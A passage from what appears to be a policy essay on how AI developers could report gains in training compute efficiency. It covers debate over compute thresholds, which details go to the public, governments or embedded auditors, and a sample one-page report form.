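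The lack of public figures already makes it harder to debate the thresholds. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June 2026, and expects it to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that such a cutoff could impose costs on smaller companies and give richer ones an edge. He said the cutoff is about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). If McCandlish is right, most of Anthropic's recent models exceed the cutoff by less than a factor of 10. Raw compute figures would settle how far the cutoff is below the leading models. Legislators also need to know how capable a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can now be, so they can judge whether a small company's model at that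 level deserves attention.

### Who should see what

A public report is the only kind that competitors' critics, investors and independent researchers can all examine, but a developer will disclose the least in it. Brinsa showed, for example, that only the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that the research speedup might exceed a factor of 2. Developers therefore need to publish the error range with any gain, and someone outside the company has to compare the public version with the full one.

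Confidential reports to a government can include absolute compute figures, which a regulator needs to compare developers. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly with industry-wide aggregates. The measures they consider most promising include the distribution of compute and capital's share of research spending, but not compute efficiency. A regulator would also need staff who can recognise a weak baseline. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, so federal reporting in the United States would probably be voluntary for now.

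An embedded auditor can see the recipe, which makes this the best arrangement for finding manipulation, but it takes skilled people. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, based on Bot Mutiny's figures, although it covered much more than efficiency. If a quarterly audit of one reference run took eight person-weeks, auditing four companies would take 128 person-weeks a year, or about three full-time auditors. METR is funded by donations, but regular audits would need steadier funding, such as a levy paid by all the companies into a common fund, so that no auditor depends on the company it audits.

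The auditor's right to publish matters as much as its access. In the 2026 assessment, METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. An efficiency audit could avoid most of this problem if the developer agreed in advance that the gain, its range and the auditor's opinion would always be public, leaving only the explanation open to redaction.

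METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for collecting such data from several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information, including trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what it could disclose, and METR then published a joint report. A joint efficiency report could work the same way, but a company with the right to approve each disclosure could keep an efficiency gain out of the report if publishing it would be inconvenient.

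Industry averages help keep each company's results confidential, but they do this poorly when only two or three companies participate. They also hide a single developer's acceleration. They are best used as a fallback for companies that refuse to publish their own efficiency gain.

The most workable arrangement combines the first three. The developer publishes the gain, gives the compute figures to the government in confidence, and shows the recipe only to the auditor. Dean and Larsen propose a similar division for compute use, in which a detailed private database supports a short public summary, such as 66 percent of compute for capabilities research. Adding an efficiency gain to the metrics that Anthropic's embedded evaluators are to monitor would require few new procedures. If the developer fears that a sudden jump would draw attention to a new method, it could delay publication by three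 months, as long as the auditor and the government receive the figure at once.

### A model report

The form below fits on one page. Its sample entries come from the worked example of a scaling ladder, where the gain is 4.1 for the training run alone and 2.6 when the compute for synthetic data and filtering is included.

| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and dates | Pretraining methods as of the day the developer froze the recipe; date of the previous report | Public |
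| Target | Loss of 2.50 per token, with loss per byte; kinds of text; any change since the last report | Public |
| Main gain | 2.6 over last year's recipe, 95 percent range 2.3 to 2.9 | Public |
| Gain for the training run alone | 4.1 with the teacher's text, 2.5 without it | Public |
| Gains at other sizes | One line for each size, with extrapolations marked as such | Public |
| Benchmark gain | Gain after all training stages; test version, harness and cap on compute per answer | Public |
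| Size of the run | Compute as a share of the largest production run | Public |
| Best production result | Loss and benchmark score of the developer's best released model | Public |
| Growth in research compute | Ratio to the previous period | Public |
| Counting rules | What the total includes and leaves out, and any change since the last report | Public |
| Use in production | Whether a production run has used every method in the recipe; if not, the gain is unconfirmed | Public |
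| Compute needed | 10²¹ FLOP for the baseline and 3.84 × 10²⁰ for the current recipe, with an itemised account | Government and auditor |
| Runs | Parameters, tokens, seeds and loss of every run, including tuning runs and failures | Auditor |
| Data and teachers | Origin of each dataset; size and training compute of each teacher model | Auditor |
| Recipe | Code, settings and a list of differences from the latest production recipe | Auditor |
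| Audit | Auditor's name and funding, runs observed, corrected gain and any disagreement | Public |
| Redactions | Kind of material withheld, the reason, and whether the auditor's opinion depends on it | Public |
| Corrections | Errors in earlier reports and their effect on the series | Public |
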